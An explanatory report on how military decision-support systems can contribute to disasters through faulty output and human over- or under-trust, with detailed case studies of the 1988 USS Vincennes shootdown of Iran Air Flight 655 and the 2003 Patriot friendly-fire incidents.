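# How decision-support systems in military command could cause a catastrophe without goal-directed AI

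## What is a decision-support system, and how can one cause a catastrophe without goals of its own?

A military decision-support system is software that gathers, sorts or interprets information, or proposes actions, for a person who then decides. Examples include a radar display that labels an approaching aircraft hostile, a program that ranks possible bombing targets, and a chatbot that drafts an intelligence summary for a general. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) traces such systems back to the 1970s, when developers relied on complex decision trees. The US Army's Missile Minder, an air-defence command system of that period, could already recommend which unit should engage which threat (Hawley, Mares and Giammanco, *The Human Side of Automation*, 2005).

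The older systems follow fixed rules, so the same input always gives the same output. Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang (2024), in *AI in Military Decision Support Systems*, give the example of a formula that calculates an aircraft's range from its fuel and speed. Newer systems infer patterns from large amounts of data. They can sort photographs, intercepted calls and social-media posts that no simple formula could handle, but it is often hard to follow how they get from input to output. Both kinds serve people all along the command chain, the sequence of people and posts that passes information up and orders down.

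Decision-support systems can contribute to a disaster, anything from the loss of an airliner to a nuclear exchange, when people believe incorrect output, and in some cases even when the output is correct. They need no aims of their own to do this, unlike the machines imagined in much writing about catastrophic AI, which pursue aims their makers never intended.

### Four functions

In a warning system, computers combine satellite and radar readings and alert a command post when missiles seem to be in the air.

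Identification means working out what a detected object is. An air-defence system keeps a record, called a track, of each object it detects. The track includes a number, a position, a course and an assigned identity. That identity may depend on IFF (identification friend or foe), a coded radio exchange by which aircraft identify themselves. The label "hostile" on a track is advice, though the person reading the screen may not recognise it as advice.

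Target nomination means proposing whom or what to attack. Israel's Habsora ("Gospel") system reportedly uses pooled intelligence to recommend targets in Gaza, while a person keeps formal authority over each strike, according to *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting* (Blanchard and Bruun, 2025).

Some systems now also generate courses of action, the military plan options from which a commander chooses. Rosen and Anderson-Samways give a hypothetical example in *AI Decision Support Systems*. An analyst picks a target and asks for ways to strike it, and the system pairs available aircraft with suitable munitions. Intelligence then arrives that the target is about to move. The analyst asks for new options using only the forces already in place, and the system returns one, noting that the available munition has a larger blast radius and giving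 a new estimate of the harm to civilians. Officers must then weigh that harm against the chance that the target escapes.

The word "support" can mislead. Nadibaidze and colleagues keep the term because everyone uses it, but they don't assume that the tools always help. Blanchard and Bruun add that these systems are meant to reduce the picture of the battlefield by filtering out clutter. A commander can therefore miss something important even when the software works as intended.

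### Advising and acting

Once someone activates it, an autonomous weapon identifies, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. It doesn't have to use AI, and some people count landmines as autonomous weapons. If an autonomous weapon mistakes a civilian for a combatant, it attacks unless something prevents it, but as Blanchard and Bruun point out, the same mistake by a decision-support system leads to harm only if a person believes the output and acts on it.

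Several levels of automation lie between the two, and engineers usually describe them with a ten-level scale that Thomas Sheridan developed. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) built the scale into a broader framework. If an unknown aircraft approaches a missile battery, for example, the crew at level 1 work out what to do without help. At level 2 the computer lists all the possible responses, at level 3 it narrows them to a few, and at level 4 it suggests one. At level 5 it carries out the suggestion if an operator approves. At level 6 it fires unless an operator vetoes it within a limited time. From level 7 up, the crew have no veto. The computer acts and then reports at level 7, reports only if asked at level 8, reports only if its program calls for it at level 9, and ignores the crew entirely at level 10.

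The 2000 paper's main addition was to apply the scale separately to four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. A missile-warning network may automate nearly all of the first two stages and leave the last two wholly to people. The leader who must choose would then know almost nothing about the attack except what the computers had reported, even though the system would count as manual if judged only by the last stage.

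Systems stop merely advising somewhere around level 5, and the same machine can operate above or below that point. The American Patriot air-defence system has one mode in which an operator must order each engagement and another in which the system fires by itself. Hawley and colleagues describe an operator who switches to the automatic mode as trading control to the computer. A level 5 system can also end up working much like a level 7 one if an officer habitually approves every recommendation without looking.

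Unlike an adviser or a simple automatic weapon, an AI agent is software that pursues an objective over many steps, choosing and carrying out actions as it goes. The National Academies' *Leveraging Unmanned Systems for Coast Guard Missions* (2020) describes autonomous systems as able to form several courses of action and select one to pursue. An adviser stops after forming them. A tool is *non-agentic* if it answers or recommends but neither pursues a goal over time nor acts on its own.

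The same software can be an adviser or an agent, depending on how it is used. A language model that only summarises intercepted messages for an officer is an adviser. The same model becomes an agent if it is given a mission, a connection to a fleet of drones and permission to decide where to send them. Anthropic's Claude, which Rosen and Anderson-Samways say is reportedly part of the US military's Maven Smart System, also writes and runs software as an agent for ordinary customers. A system can also combine both roles. In the strike-planning example above, Rosen and Anderson-Samways describe AI agents that collect and combine intelligence inside a system that, as a whole, only advises. The danger discussed here would remain if every agent in that system were replaced with a fixed formula that gave the same wrong answer, even if a strict definition might call the system agentic.

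### Trusting a machine too much or too little

Automation bias means relying on a machine's output more than its accuracy warrants, even when other evidence contradicts it. For example, a watch officer might hear a pilot's routine civilian radio call but still treat the aircraft as an attacker because the display marks it hostile. Experimenters have measured how often people show this bias.

*AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) distinguishes two forms of automation bias. In an error of commission, a person acts on wrong advice, as when a missile crew fires on a friendly jet that their system has classified as an incoming missile. In an error of omission, a person fails to act because the machine gave no alert, as when a sentry ignores the buzz of a drone overhead because the drone detector is silent. Omissions are easy to forget because there is no bad recommendation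 to find afterwards.

People also make the opposite mistake, called algorithm aversion, which is rejecting a machine's advice when it is right. After a week of false alarms, for example, a crew might dismiss a real one. The Modern War Institute's *The System and the Singularity* describes soldiers as liable either to distrust a system outright or to trust it until they no longer question it. A safeguard against one mistake can easily encourage the other. Officers who are repeatedly told that the computer makes mistakes may stop listening to it when it matters.

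Whether people can avoid both depends on what they can check. An opaque recommendation is advice whose sources, reasoning or uncertainty the user cannot inspect in the time available. For example, a commander gets a building's coordinates and a confidence score of 92 per cent, with four minutes to decide and no view of the images behind the score. The definition includes the time available because an analyst with a day to work might inspect the same recommendation quite easily.

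A confidence score means little without the base rate, which is how common the thing looked for is among everything the system examines. Suppose a system scans a million vehicles, of which 100 are missile launchers. It detects 99 per cent of the launchers and wrongly flags only 1 per cent of everything else. It will then find 99 launchers and also flag 9,999 harmless vehicles, so that

99 / (99 + 9,999) ≈ 0.0098.

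Fewer than one flag in a hundred marks a real launcher, but an officer who has heard that the system is "99 per cent accurate" would naturally assume that nearly all of them do. The events that matter most in war, such as a surprise nuclear attack, are extremely rare, so the share of flags that are false is highest where a false alarm would do the most harm.

### From a wrong output to a war

A bad output becomes a catastrophe through five links. Imagine two hostile states with a snowbound border between them.

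1. *Faulty data or inference.* An image-recognition program learned to spot missile launchers from summer photographs. It classifies a convoy of snow-covered timber lorries as launchers.
2. *A recommendation.* A targeting tool takes in that classification and puts the convoy at the top of its list.
3. *Human acceptance.* An analyst with forty entries to review before the hour is out looks at a blurred image, sees what the label leads one to expect, and confirms it.
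4. *An order.* A commander who believes that the launchers are about to fire orders a strike.
5. *The adversary's response.* The neighbouring government sees an unprovoked attack on its civilians and retaliates against airfields.

None of these steps requires a machine with goals. The image program computes a score and the targeting tool sorts by it, and both would do the same whatever the lorries carried. The people involved do have goals: the analyst wants to finish the list, the commander wants to protect the troops, and the other government wants to deter a further attack. These goals are reasonable, but they lead to disaster because the people pursuing them act on a false belief that they did not have the time or means to check.

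The chain can also begin when a system misses a real threat and nobody prepares for it. It can stop at any step, for example if the analyst asks for a second image or the neighbour waits for an explanation. Most errors presumably end in some such way. A safeguard is anything that makes the chain more likely to stop, and its value depends heavily on which step it affects. Better training data, for instance, would not deter an adversary who is determined to retaliate.

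The adversary's response can escalate the conflict. *Dangerous Thresholds* (2008), by Forrest Morgan and colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation, defines escalation as an increase in a conflict's intensity or scope that crosses a threshold at least one side considers significant. It distinguishes two kinds of unintended escalation. Accidental escalation comes from an operational mistake, such as bombing the wrong building, straying over a border, or the strike on the timber lorries. Inadvertent escalation comes from a deliberate act that crosses a threshold the attacker did not know the other side had. Suppose a planning tool recommends destroying a radar, and the attack goes as planned. If the enemy also relied on that radar to warn of nuclear attack, its leaders may conclude that a nuclear strike is coming.

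The tool in the radar case identified the target correctly and every operator did what the plan required, so accuracy is only a partial defence. RAND's remedies for accidents are training, discipline and clear rules of engagement, while its remedy for inadvertent escalation is for each side to try to learn and state where the thresholds lie. A leader who orders retaliation after a false missile warning doesn't fit neatly into either category, because the leader escalates deliberately and knowingly, but for a false reason.

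### Is this just human error?

A sceptic may answer that all this is ordinary human error that happens to involve a computer. People confirmed the target and gave the order, and armies made disastrous mistakes long before they had software. Much of this is right. RAND calls it almost axiomatic that people escalate with weapons and that weapons do not escalate. Kahn (2025), in *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading*, likewise argues that the real risks come from how people use military AI and over-rely on it. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) has also told the United Nations that decision-support systems may help to avoid or reduce civilian harm, provided that militaries design and use them well.

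Still, "human error" is too coarse a description to be much use, because people make different errors with different tools. Kahn and colleagues observe that automation in cars might eliminate accidents from distracted driving but create new ones from drivers who trust the autopilot too far. Hawley and colleagues describe a similar problem in air defence. Automation turns operators into supervisors of a process they used to run by hand, and supervisors tend to lose their grasp of the situation and, over time, their skills.

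The tool can also make errors spread faster. Suppose that a staff working by hand proposes 500 targets, of which 2 per cent are wrong, and that reviewers miss one wrong target in ten, which leads to one mistaken strike. If a tool halves the error rate but proposes 10,000 targets, there will be ten mistaken strikes, even if the reviewers stay equally careful with twenty times the work. These invented figures show how a more accurate system can do more damage in total, and one mistake may be enough to start a war. Unlike a tired analyst's misreading of one photograph, a flaw in shared software repeats the error in every headquarters that runs it.

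A decision-support system can also cause harm because people trust its output. Kahn and colleagues cite the British Post Office, whose faulty accounting system led to the wrongful prosecution of 736 sub-postmasters. Despite substantial evidence that the system was at fault, those who relied on it found it easier to believe that hundreds of sub-postmasters were thieves. A rumour from a clerk would hardly have persuaded them of this.

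Military Times' *The military's fabled human in the loop for AI is dangerously misleading* (2026) argues that the usual safeguard, requiring a person to approve before force is used, fails when approving is that person's only job, because nobody can concentrate for long on a job that consists mostly of doing nothing. More human control is not always safer. Kahn notes that the US Navy tells F/A-18 pilots to keep their hands off the stick during a catapult launch, because the flight computer does it better and a pilot's correction makes a crash more likely. But catapult launches happen thousands of times under much the same conditions, so the Navy has had ample opportunity to learn when to leave the computer alone. No military has a comparable record of real nuclear attacks against which to test its warning systems.

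## Why did the USS Vincennes shoot down an airliner that its combat system was tracking correctly?

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes fired two missiles at what its captain, Will Rogers, believed was an Iranian F-14 fighter diving towards the ship. The aircraft was Iran Air Flight 655, an Airbus on a scheduled flight from Bandar Abbas in Iran to Dubai, and all 290 people on board died. The cruiser carried Aegis, a combat system that combines a powerful radar with computers, displays and missiles. Aegis had tracked the airliner accurately from takeoff, and its recordings show the aircraft climbing until the missiles hit it.

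Rear Admiral William Fogarty led the official inquiry, which produced the U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988). His team compared the crew's testimony with the ship's data tapes. The tapes recorded each track's position, altitude and identification codes, and the button presses of most operators. They did not record what Rogers and his two senior advisers did at their consoles, which has prolonged one dispute about the case.

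### The seven minutes

Iran and Iraq had been at war since 1980, and American warships had been escorting Kuwaiti tankers through the Gulf since 1987. In May of that year an Iraqi aircraft attacked the frigate USS Stark by mistake, and the Navy then made clear to commanders that they did not have to wait for an enemy to shoot first. In late June 1988 Iran moved at least one F-14 to Bandar Abbas, an airfield used by both airliners and military aircraft. Intelligence officers also warned of a possible attack over the 4 July weekend.

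On the morning of 3 July, Iranian gunboats fired on the Vincennes's helicopter. The cruiser and a frigate, the Elmer Montgomery, went after the boats and opened fire at 10:13 Iranian time. Four minutes later Flight 655 took off, 27 minutes late.

The cruiser's radar picked up the airliner over the runway, 47 nautical miles away. An operator labelled the track "unknown, assumed enemy" because a standing order required that label for every track that began in Iran. The airliner was answering IFF interrogations with the code 6760 in Mode III, which both civil and military aircraft use.

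The first radio warning went out at 10:19. At about 10:20 the ship's identification supervisor saw a code in Mode II, which only military aircraft use, and announced a possible F-14 over the internal voice circuit. Another sailor tagged the track "F-14" on the large display. Around the same time, one of the ship's two main guns jammed. The cruiser was moving at 30 knots, and it turned so hard to aim the other gun that books and loose equipment fell from the desks.

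At 10:21 the Vincennes told the task force commander, Rear Admiral Anthony Less, that it would fire at 20 miles unless the aircraft turned away. Less agreed but told the ship to warn the aircraft first. One officer noticed that the aircraft was slowly climbing, jumped up and said "possible COMAIR", meaning commercial aircraft. Rogers raised a hand to acknowledge it. When the aircraft reached 20 miles, Rogers held his fire because the ship had detected none of the radar emissions that a fighter might give off.

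At about 10:23:45 the tactical information coordinator, a petty officer who passed track reports around the combat centre, began to report that the aircraft was losing height. Rogers turned the firing key at 10:24:05. The missiles launched 17 seconds later and hit the airliner 21 seconds after that.

| Iranian time | Distance (nautical miles) | Altitude in the Aegis data (feet) | What crew members reported or later remembered |
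|---|---|---|---|
| 10:17 | 47 | 900 | Unknown, assumed enemy |
| 10:20 | 34 | 6,160 | Military code, possible F-14 |
| 10:22 | 20 | about 10,000 | Altitude starting to fall |
| 10:23 | 15 | 11,000 | 7,700 feet |
| 10:24:22 | 10 | 12,950 | 7,800 feet |
| 10:24:43 | 8 | 13,500 | 7,000 to 7,800 feet |

The pilot never answered the warnings. Fogarty counted nine of them, five on a military distress frequency and four on the international civil one. *The Fog of War* (Cox, 2018), a history by the director of the Navy's history office, gives seven on the military frequency and three on the civil one. The task force's briefing for arriving ships had said that airliners would not answer on the military frequency. The calls on the civil frequency described an "unknown" or "unidentified" aircraft by its course, speed and altitude, so a pilot who heard one might not have known it was meant for him.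 Fogarty thought the pilot was probably not listening to that frequency, since he was busy with the climb and with air traffic control.

American ships in the Gulf each had only one VHF radio, which they kept on the distress frequency, and retuning it could take an hour. So nobody on the Vincennes could hear the pilot tell controllers at about 10:24 that he was climbing through 12,000 feet.

### A military code and a late flight

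The Mode II code came from a separate box beside the supervisor's console. An operator questioned an aircraft by selecting its track and setting a "range gate", the band of distance from which the box would accept replies. The gate did not follow the aircraft, so the operator had to move it by hand. The supervisor left it over Bandar Abbas for almost 90 seconds while the airliner flew towards the ship.

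The weather that day trapped radio signals close to the sea, so they travelled much further than usual. A military aircraft parked at Bandar Abbas could therefore have sent the reply that appeared in the box. Fogarty could not establish which aircraft sent it, but the tapes show that the central Aegis computers, which match each code to a track, never received a Mode II reply from Flight 655. The tactical information coordinator questioned Flight 655 again and got only a Mode III reply, but the crew could already see the label "F-14" and nobody removed it.

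When the track first appeared, the supervisor had also checked it against a timetable of civilian flights. The timetable, which the ships had received only five days earlier, gave 09:50 as Flight 655's departure time, and it was now 10:17. Cox also blames the darkness of the room and a difference in time zones between Bandar Abbas and Dubai for the failed match. A late airliner would fail this check just as a fighter would, so the result should hardly have made anyone more confident that the track was a fighter.

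### Why did the crew think it was diving?

Rogers and his advisers sat in front of four large screens that showed each aircraft as a symbol, with a line for its course and speed and a short label such as "F-14". The screens could not show altitude as it changed. The radar operators could not tell an aircraft's size, so an Airbus looked the same to them as a fighter.

Altitude appeared only as a number on a small read-out at each console. No arrow or word showed whether an aircraft was climbing, so an operator had to remember an earlier figure and compare it with the new one, amid shouting and the noise of gunfire. The read-out also gave the aircraft's distance, which really was falling. Fogarty suggested that the coordinator might have confused the two numbers, or called out only distances, which others took for altitudes.

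The display explains a lot, but it can't be the whole explanation. Even without comparing two readings, anyone who looked at the read-out just before launch would have seen an altitude above 12,000 feet, nowhere near 7,800. The officer who said "possible COMAIR" had noticed that the aircraft was climbing.

Another explanation, often given in later accounts, is that the crew read the altitude of the wrong aircraft. The Vincennes first numbered the airliner 4474. The frigate USS Sides, about 18 miles away, reported the same aircraft over the shared data link as 4131. Aegis combined the two tracks under 4131 without alerting anyone to the change. Another ship then used 4474 for an American attack jet more than 100 miles away over the Gulf of Oman.

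Dotterway's (1992) master's thesis at the Naval Postgraduate School, *Systematic Analysis of Complex Dynamic Systems*, gives Rogers's version of what followed. Rogers asked what 4474 was doing. Somebody typed in the old number instead of selecting the symbol on the screen, and read out the data for the jet, which was descending at about 450 knots. Cox presents this account as fact.

The tapes confirm part of this account. The number changed, and an operator selected 4474 for five seconds during the minute after 10:22. The jet with that number was then at 11,900 feet and flying at 448 knots. The speed is the best evidence for Rogers's version. Several of the crew remembered about 445 or 450 knots, and the ship's first written report gave 445, although the airliner never went much above 385.

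The rest of this explanation is weaker. The read-out for 4474 would also have given a distance of 110 miles and a bearing well away from Bandar Abbas, so the operator would have had to overlook both. A single five-second look would have given him only one altitude, which can't show a descent. Track 4474 also dropped out of the system forty seconds after the operator selected it, so it was gone by about the time the coordinator began his false reports. The track may have given somebody the wrong speed and started the idea of a dive, but it could hardly have been the source of the later altitude reports.

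Dotterway plotted the altitudes that crew members remembered, after removing two that looked out of place and six that were close to the true values. The remaining altitudes fell over time, with a correlation of −0.84, or −0.90 with the reading from track 4474 included. She concluded that the crew had been watching a second aircraft. But sailors who wrongly believed that the airliner was diving would have remembered falling altitudes whether they had read the jet's data or only expected a dive, and she had removed the memories that fitted the airliner's climb.

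Fogarty rejected a similar explanation because he found that no second aircraft shared the number 4131 on the data link during those minutes. His finding does not rule out a mix-up over 4474, which had belonged first to the airliner and then to the jet. Rogers told Dotterway that the track number was only one piece of the puzzle. That seems about right, since no recording shows anyone giving him the jet's altitude.

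### Stress, the captain and the chain of reports

The official investigators concluded that stress and expectation had distorted what the crew perceived. Fogarty brought in two Navy medical specialists, who proposed that the coordinator had unconsciously made the data fit the attack he expected. They called this "scenario fulfillment".

There is good evidence that the crew were under strain. One weapons operator pressed the same button more than twenty times before a colleague had completed the steps needed to make it work. One witness said the aircraft was at 7,800 feet when it was six miles from the ship, but according to Fogarty it was not at that height until 33 seconds after the missiles hit, as it fell towards the sea. This error is also a reason for caution, since some of the false altitudes may have entered people's memories after the event. The specialists arrived after the hearings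 had closed, and the inquiry said only that stress "may have" played a major role.

The crew had some reason to expect a fighter. In the month before the shootdown, American ships in the Gulf issued 150 challenges to aircraft, 125 of them to Iranian military aircraft and two to airliners. Yet more than a thousand commercial flights crossed the region each week. A crew that judged by the aircraft it usually challenged would have badly underestimated the chance that a given radar track was an airliner.

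Some of the signs that worried Rogers fitted an airliner just as well. The aircraft seemed to be heading straight for the ship, but the gunfight had taken the Vincennes to within a mile of the centre of a civilian airway. Rogers thought it suspicious that the aircraft was three or four miles off the centreline, though the airway was 20 miles wide.

The cruiser's tapes showed the airliner climbing, sailors on the Sides also saw it climb, and its pilot reported the climb to controllers. The evidence from outside the cruiser matters because some people in Washington understandably suspected at the time that the Navy was blaming the crew to protect an expensive weapon. Time magazine reported in 1988 that critics thought Aegis was poorly tested and better suited to the open ocean. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, had first told the public that Aegis tracked the aircraft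 descending at 7,500 feet, which the tapes contradicted.

Other officers blamed Rogers. According to Cox, the Vincennes was known as a "robo-cruiser", partly for its technology and partly for how aggressively Rogers handled it. That morning he took the ship 50 miles from its assigned station, and a superior ordered him back. He turned round again when the helicopter reported gunfire, and followed the boats into Iranian waters. When Less gave permission to fire on the boats, he did not know the ship was in Iranian waters.

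This explains why the cruiser was fighting underneath an airway while its captain focused on the boats. It does much less to explain the F-14 label or the false altitude. Rogers also did not fire as soon as he had permission, at 20 miles, but waited until the aircraft was about half that distance away.

The way Rogers had organised his crew fits the errors more closely. He had moved his most trusted air-defence officer into a new post beside him, which left a less experienced officer to run the air-defence team. The trusted officer also had to talk to the task force by radio, so he had less time to examine the track. The coordinator thought the new team leader was weak and began acting as leader himself, calling out reports whenever the circuit was free and eventually yelling them.

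General George Crist, who commanded American forces in the region, pointed out that the trusted officer could have checked the altitude by glancing at the console in front of him. The officer told the inquiry that "data to me doesn't mean anything, because I reacted to people". Rogers did not normally use his own read-out, because he thought his operators were better trained to read it. The false altitude reached him through two people he had reason to trust, and neither he nor his adviser had checked it.

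Sources disagree about how well trained the crew were. Fogarty found them adequately trained, apart from the team leader. A harsher article from the reference publisher EBSCO says an officer in charge of the surface battle stuck notes on his radar screen because he was unfamiliar with Aegis. The ship had left for the Gulf at short notice and missed two of the exercises that ships usually completed before deploying.

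### Was it automation bias?

Kahn and colleagues interpret the Vincennes shootdown as a case of a crew overriding correct data. That is the opposite of automation bias, which people often use the case to illustrate. Fogarty's opinion supports their interpretation, because he thought Rogers might not have fired if Aegis had been his only source of information.

On altitude they are clearly closer to the truth, because Aegis showed the correct altitude and the crew still got it wrong. But "overrode" is too strong a word for what some of the crew did. It suggests that they looked at the data and decided against it, whereas Rogers's adviser didn't look. They trusted what a colleague said and assumed it matched what Aegis showed. Nobody distrusted the system, so this was not quite algorithm aversion either.

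The F-14 label is a better example of over-reliance. A machine displayed a military code, a sailor attached it to the wrong aircraft, and the crew kept believing the label after a second interrogation failed to produce the code. Once the label was on the large screen, it would have looked like part of the Aegis picture, even though a person had put it there. Aegis never identified the aircraft as a fighter, and Crowe noted that nobody had advertised the system as able to identify aircraft types.

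Over-reliance on Aegis also extended beyond the Vincennes. Admiral Less had no usable live data of his own, and Fogarty listed confidence in the system among Less's reasons for agreeing to the engagement.

David Carlson, the commander of the less advanced Sides, judged the aircraft more accurately than the crew of the Vincennes did. He told the inquiry that he considered it no threat because it was not heading close to his ship, it gave off no fighter's radar signals, and he doubted that F-14s could do much against ships. When the Sides pointed a missile-guidance radar at the aircraft, Cox writes, it did not react as a fighter probably would have. Airliners don't normally carry equipment to detect such a radar. Two of Carlson's sailors identified the aircraft as a civilian flight and said they had reported this, although the officer they named did not remember it. According to Cox, Carlson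 also concluded that it was an airliner but kept quiet because he assumed that the Aegis cruiser had a better picture than he did. The U.S. Naval Institute's *Vincennes Case Study* suggests that he realized this only after the airliner fell. If Cox is right, Carlson's trust in Aegis kept a correct warning from reaching the Vincennes.

Neither description covers the whole case, and they imply different remedies. Teaching the crew to be more sceptical of Aegis would not have corrected the altitude error and might have made it worse, but if they had been trained to believe whatever was on the screen, they would still have accepted the F-14 label.

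Crowe doubted that either error mattered much. He argued in his comments on the U.S. Department of Defense report that the aircraft would still have been "unidentified assumed hostile" without the F-14 label, and that Rogers would have had to treat it the same way. The false reports of a dive came only 20 to 30 seconds before the decision to fire. Crist disagreed with Crowe about the last of these reports, which he thought might have been pivotal.

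Crowe's argument about the label is plausible. Rogers had already told Less that he meant to fire, before anyone reported a dive to him. But he had held fire at 20 miles because one sign of a fighter was missing, so he was still weighing evidence. An accurate report that the aircraft was above 12,000 feet and climbing might have made him wait longer. If Crowe was right that the default label was enough, much of the fault lay with the order to label every aircraft from Iran an assumed enemy before anyone had examined it.

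### What the Navy changed

Fogarty asked the Navy to consider putting altitude on the large screens and to make the range gate follow the selected aircraft. Crowe also wanted the screens to show the word "ascending" or "descending", and wanted captains to have some way to pick out the crucial information. Fogarty also recommended strengthening the air-defence team leader's post and relieving Rogers's adviser of radio duty. He proposed that some target drones in missile exercises fly like airliners and transmit civilian codes.

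In August 1988 the Defense Secretary, Frank Carlucci, said that the Navy would modify the displays and give Aegis operators psychological tests, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors*. He disciplined nobody and withdrew a letter of censure that one officer had already received. In 2024 an Aegis cruiser again misidentified an aircraft and shot down an American fighter.

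The task force revised its radio warnings within weeks. Fogarty advised against changing the rules of engagement, but Crist said he would correct the order to label every track from Iran an assumed enemy.

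## Why did air-defence crews shoot down friendly aircraft in 2003 and 2024?

The crew of the Vincennes got the airliner's altitude wrong even though their computers had it right. During the US-led invasion of Iraq that began in March 2003, by contrast, the computers in the US Army's Patriot batteries misclassified allied jets as incoming missiles, and the crews accepted the classification. Patriots shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three airmen, and the pilot of an American F-16 fired on a battery whose radar had locked on to his jet. In December 2024, a US Navy cruiser shot down another F/A-18 over the Red Sea.

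### How Patriot classified a track

A Patriot battery has a radar, several launchers and a van in which two operators watch a digital map of the sky. Icons on the map mark each object as friend, foe or unknown, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a 'Friendly Fire' Failing*. A battalion command post collects reports from several batteries and can order them to fire.

The software classifies an object by how it flies and whether it answers IFF. A ballistic missile follows a predictable arc, so the computer can estimate where it was launched and where it will land. An anti-radiation missile, which homes in on a radar's signal, flies straight at the battery. If an object meets all the criteria for one of these classes, the matching symbol appears on the screen. An operator who doubts the symbol can call up more data, including the object's speed, if there is time.

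Patriot's semi-automatic mode, in which an operator must approve each launch, is roughly level 5 on Sheridan's scale. Its automatic mode, in which an operator can only veto a launch, is roughly level 6.

John Hawley, a psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory, has worked on Patriot and similar systems for more than 35 years. In *Patriot Wars* (2017), he traces Patriot's automatic mode to Safeguard, an American system for stopping nuclear missiles at the edge of space, where little else would be flying. Patriot works lower down, where objects are much easier to misidentify. The Army's first guidance told units not to use the automatic mode. But ballistic missiles arrive too fast for people to manage every step of an engagement, and in the 1991 Gulf War crews switched it on against Iraqi Scuds. The Army was very pleased with the result and afterwards relied on the automatic mode more than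 Hawley thought safe.

### The Tornado

In the early hours of 23 March 2003, local time, two Royal Air Force Tornados were returning to their base in Kuwait from a mission over Iraq. As the second began its descent, a Patriot crew's system displayed it as an anti-radiation missile coming directly at them. The crew sent an identification friend-or-foe (IFF) query, got no reply and fired. Their missile hit the Tornado at about 18,000 feet and killed both men on board.

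The crew had obeyed their rules of engagement, which allowed them to fire at an anti-radiation missile in self-defence. British investigators nevertheless found many contributory causes, listed in the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004). The first was Patriot's classification of the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile. Patriot's programmers had based the criteria on such missiles from all over the world, and they were so broad that a jet coming down to land met them. The investigators thought the programmers should have considered only the missiles Iraq was likely to fire.

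IFF failed in two ways. The battery's equipment for Mode 4, the encrypted form, was working, but the Tornado's transponder did not reply. Ground crew had tested the transponder before the engines started, yet the investigators found no firm evidence that it replied to anyone during the flight. They suspected a power failure that set off no cockpit warning. The airmen could not follow the procedure for flying home without IFF because they did not know they needed to. The battery also lacked the codes for Mode 1, a simpler form that all coalition aircraft used. The investigators thought this made the accident more likely, although a transponder without power might not have replied in Mode 1 either.

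The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach their battalion only through a radio relay at a neighbouring battery and had no access to the wider picture of the airspace. The investigators believed that this picture would have made the crew more likely to recognise a friendly aircraft whose IFF had broken.

British investigators found that the Patriot crew had about a minute to decide. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007), a study of the US Army's programme for fitting equipment to its users, gives less than ten seconds. The British figure is probably better for the whole decision, since the investigators had witness statements and the aircraft's data recorder. Hawley may have counted only the last part. If the crew had waited, the Tornado's path would have changed and Patriot would probably have reclassified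 it, but the Army had trained them not to wait.

The American inquiry put more weight on the broken transponder. It concluded that the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense" and found no negligence, according to a military news story, *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). The broken transponder was certainly a cause, but sooner or later another will fail, and a system that treats every silent aircraft on a landing approach as a missile will make the same mistake. McCarthy (2013), in *A System Theoretic Safety Analysis of Friendly Fire Prevention*, uses the case to argue that investigators should look at how the parts of a system interact instead of stopping at the part that broke. That approach suits this accident well because the Tornado was flying the published route home, and the route's planners had not allowed for the positions of the Patriot batteries.

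### The F-16 and the F/A-18

On 24 March a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16 about 30 miles south of Najaf. The pilot mistook the battery for an Iraqi one and fired an anti-radiation missile, which damaged the radar but hurt nobody. Philip Coyle, a former head of testing at the Pentagon, told the Los Angeles Times that the pilot "did the right thing". Pilots had reason to be nervous. Lambeth's history of the air war, quoted in The National Interest's *Fact*, describes airmen who had to release chaff, manoeuvre hard and radio for help before a Patriot would break its lock.

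It is not clear what the Patriot system had identified the F-16 as, whether IFF had failed or how many seconds the pilot had to react. StrategyPage's *Air Defense* (2003), a short online commentary, reports that the battery's crew had left the system on automatic while they took cover from mortar fire. If so, nobody was at the console to stop a launch, but official investigators have not publicly confirmed this account.

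The third incident happened just after midnight on 2 April. Lieutenant Nathan White and another Navy pilot were flying F/A-18s back to their carrier from central Iraq. A Patriot battery reported a ballistic missile, and the battalion command post accepted the report. Seconds later a second battery, nearer the front, detected the same thing and concluded that it was the missile's target. According to The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), military investigators found that each unit's report made the other units more confident. Two Patriot missiles destroyed White's jet and killed him.

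Hawley's later account differs. He thinks electromagnetic interference with the radar created a false missile track. After the Tornado was shot down, commanders had ordered batteries to keep their launchers on standby so that someone could take a second look before anything fired, but the batteries stayed in automatic mode. The tactical director, an officer at the command post, then ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready". The director wanted only to prepare, and either did not know or forgot that a ready launcher in automatic mode would fire. The interceptor's seeker found no missile and picked up White's jet instead.

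So it is uncertain whether Patriot misidentified the jet as a missile or reported a missile where there was nothing. Both kinds of error were common. In *Blue On Blue* (2004), Robert Riggs, a television journalist who travelled with one of the Patriot units, describes hundreds of false missile tracks as well as friendly aircraft that appeared as missiles. None of the battalion's data recorders was working, so we may never know which error occurred. The answer matters for the remedy because, if Hawley is right, Patriot was following a track with no aircraft in it, and even a perfect transponder on White's aircraft might not have saved him.

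Riggs's unnamed Army sources support Hawley about the order. They also explain why the track was convincing. It looked unlike earlier false ones, and several batteries seemed to be following it. The screen showed a launch point in Iraq and an impact point on the battery itself, with seconds to go. The operators could have checked the object's speed, but the missiles launched before anyone did.

Agreement between several batteries should have counted for less than it did. Three matching reports are strong evidence when their errors are independent. These reports came from the same kind of equipment running the same software, so whatever caused an error in one could easily have caused the same error in the others.

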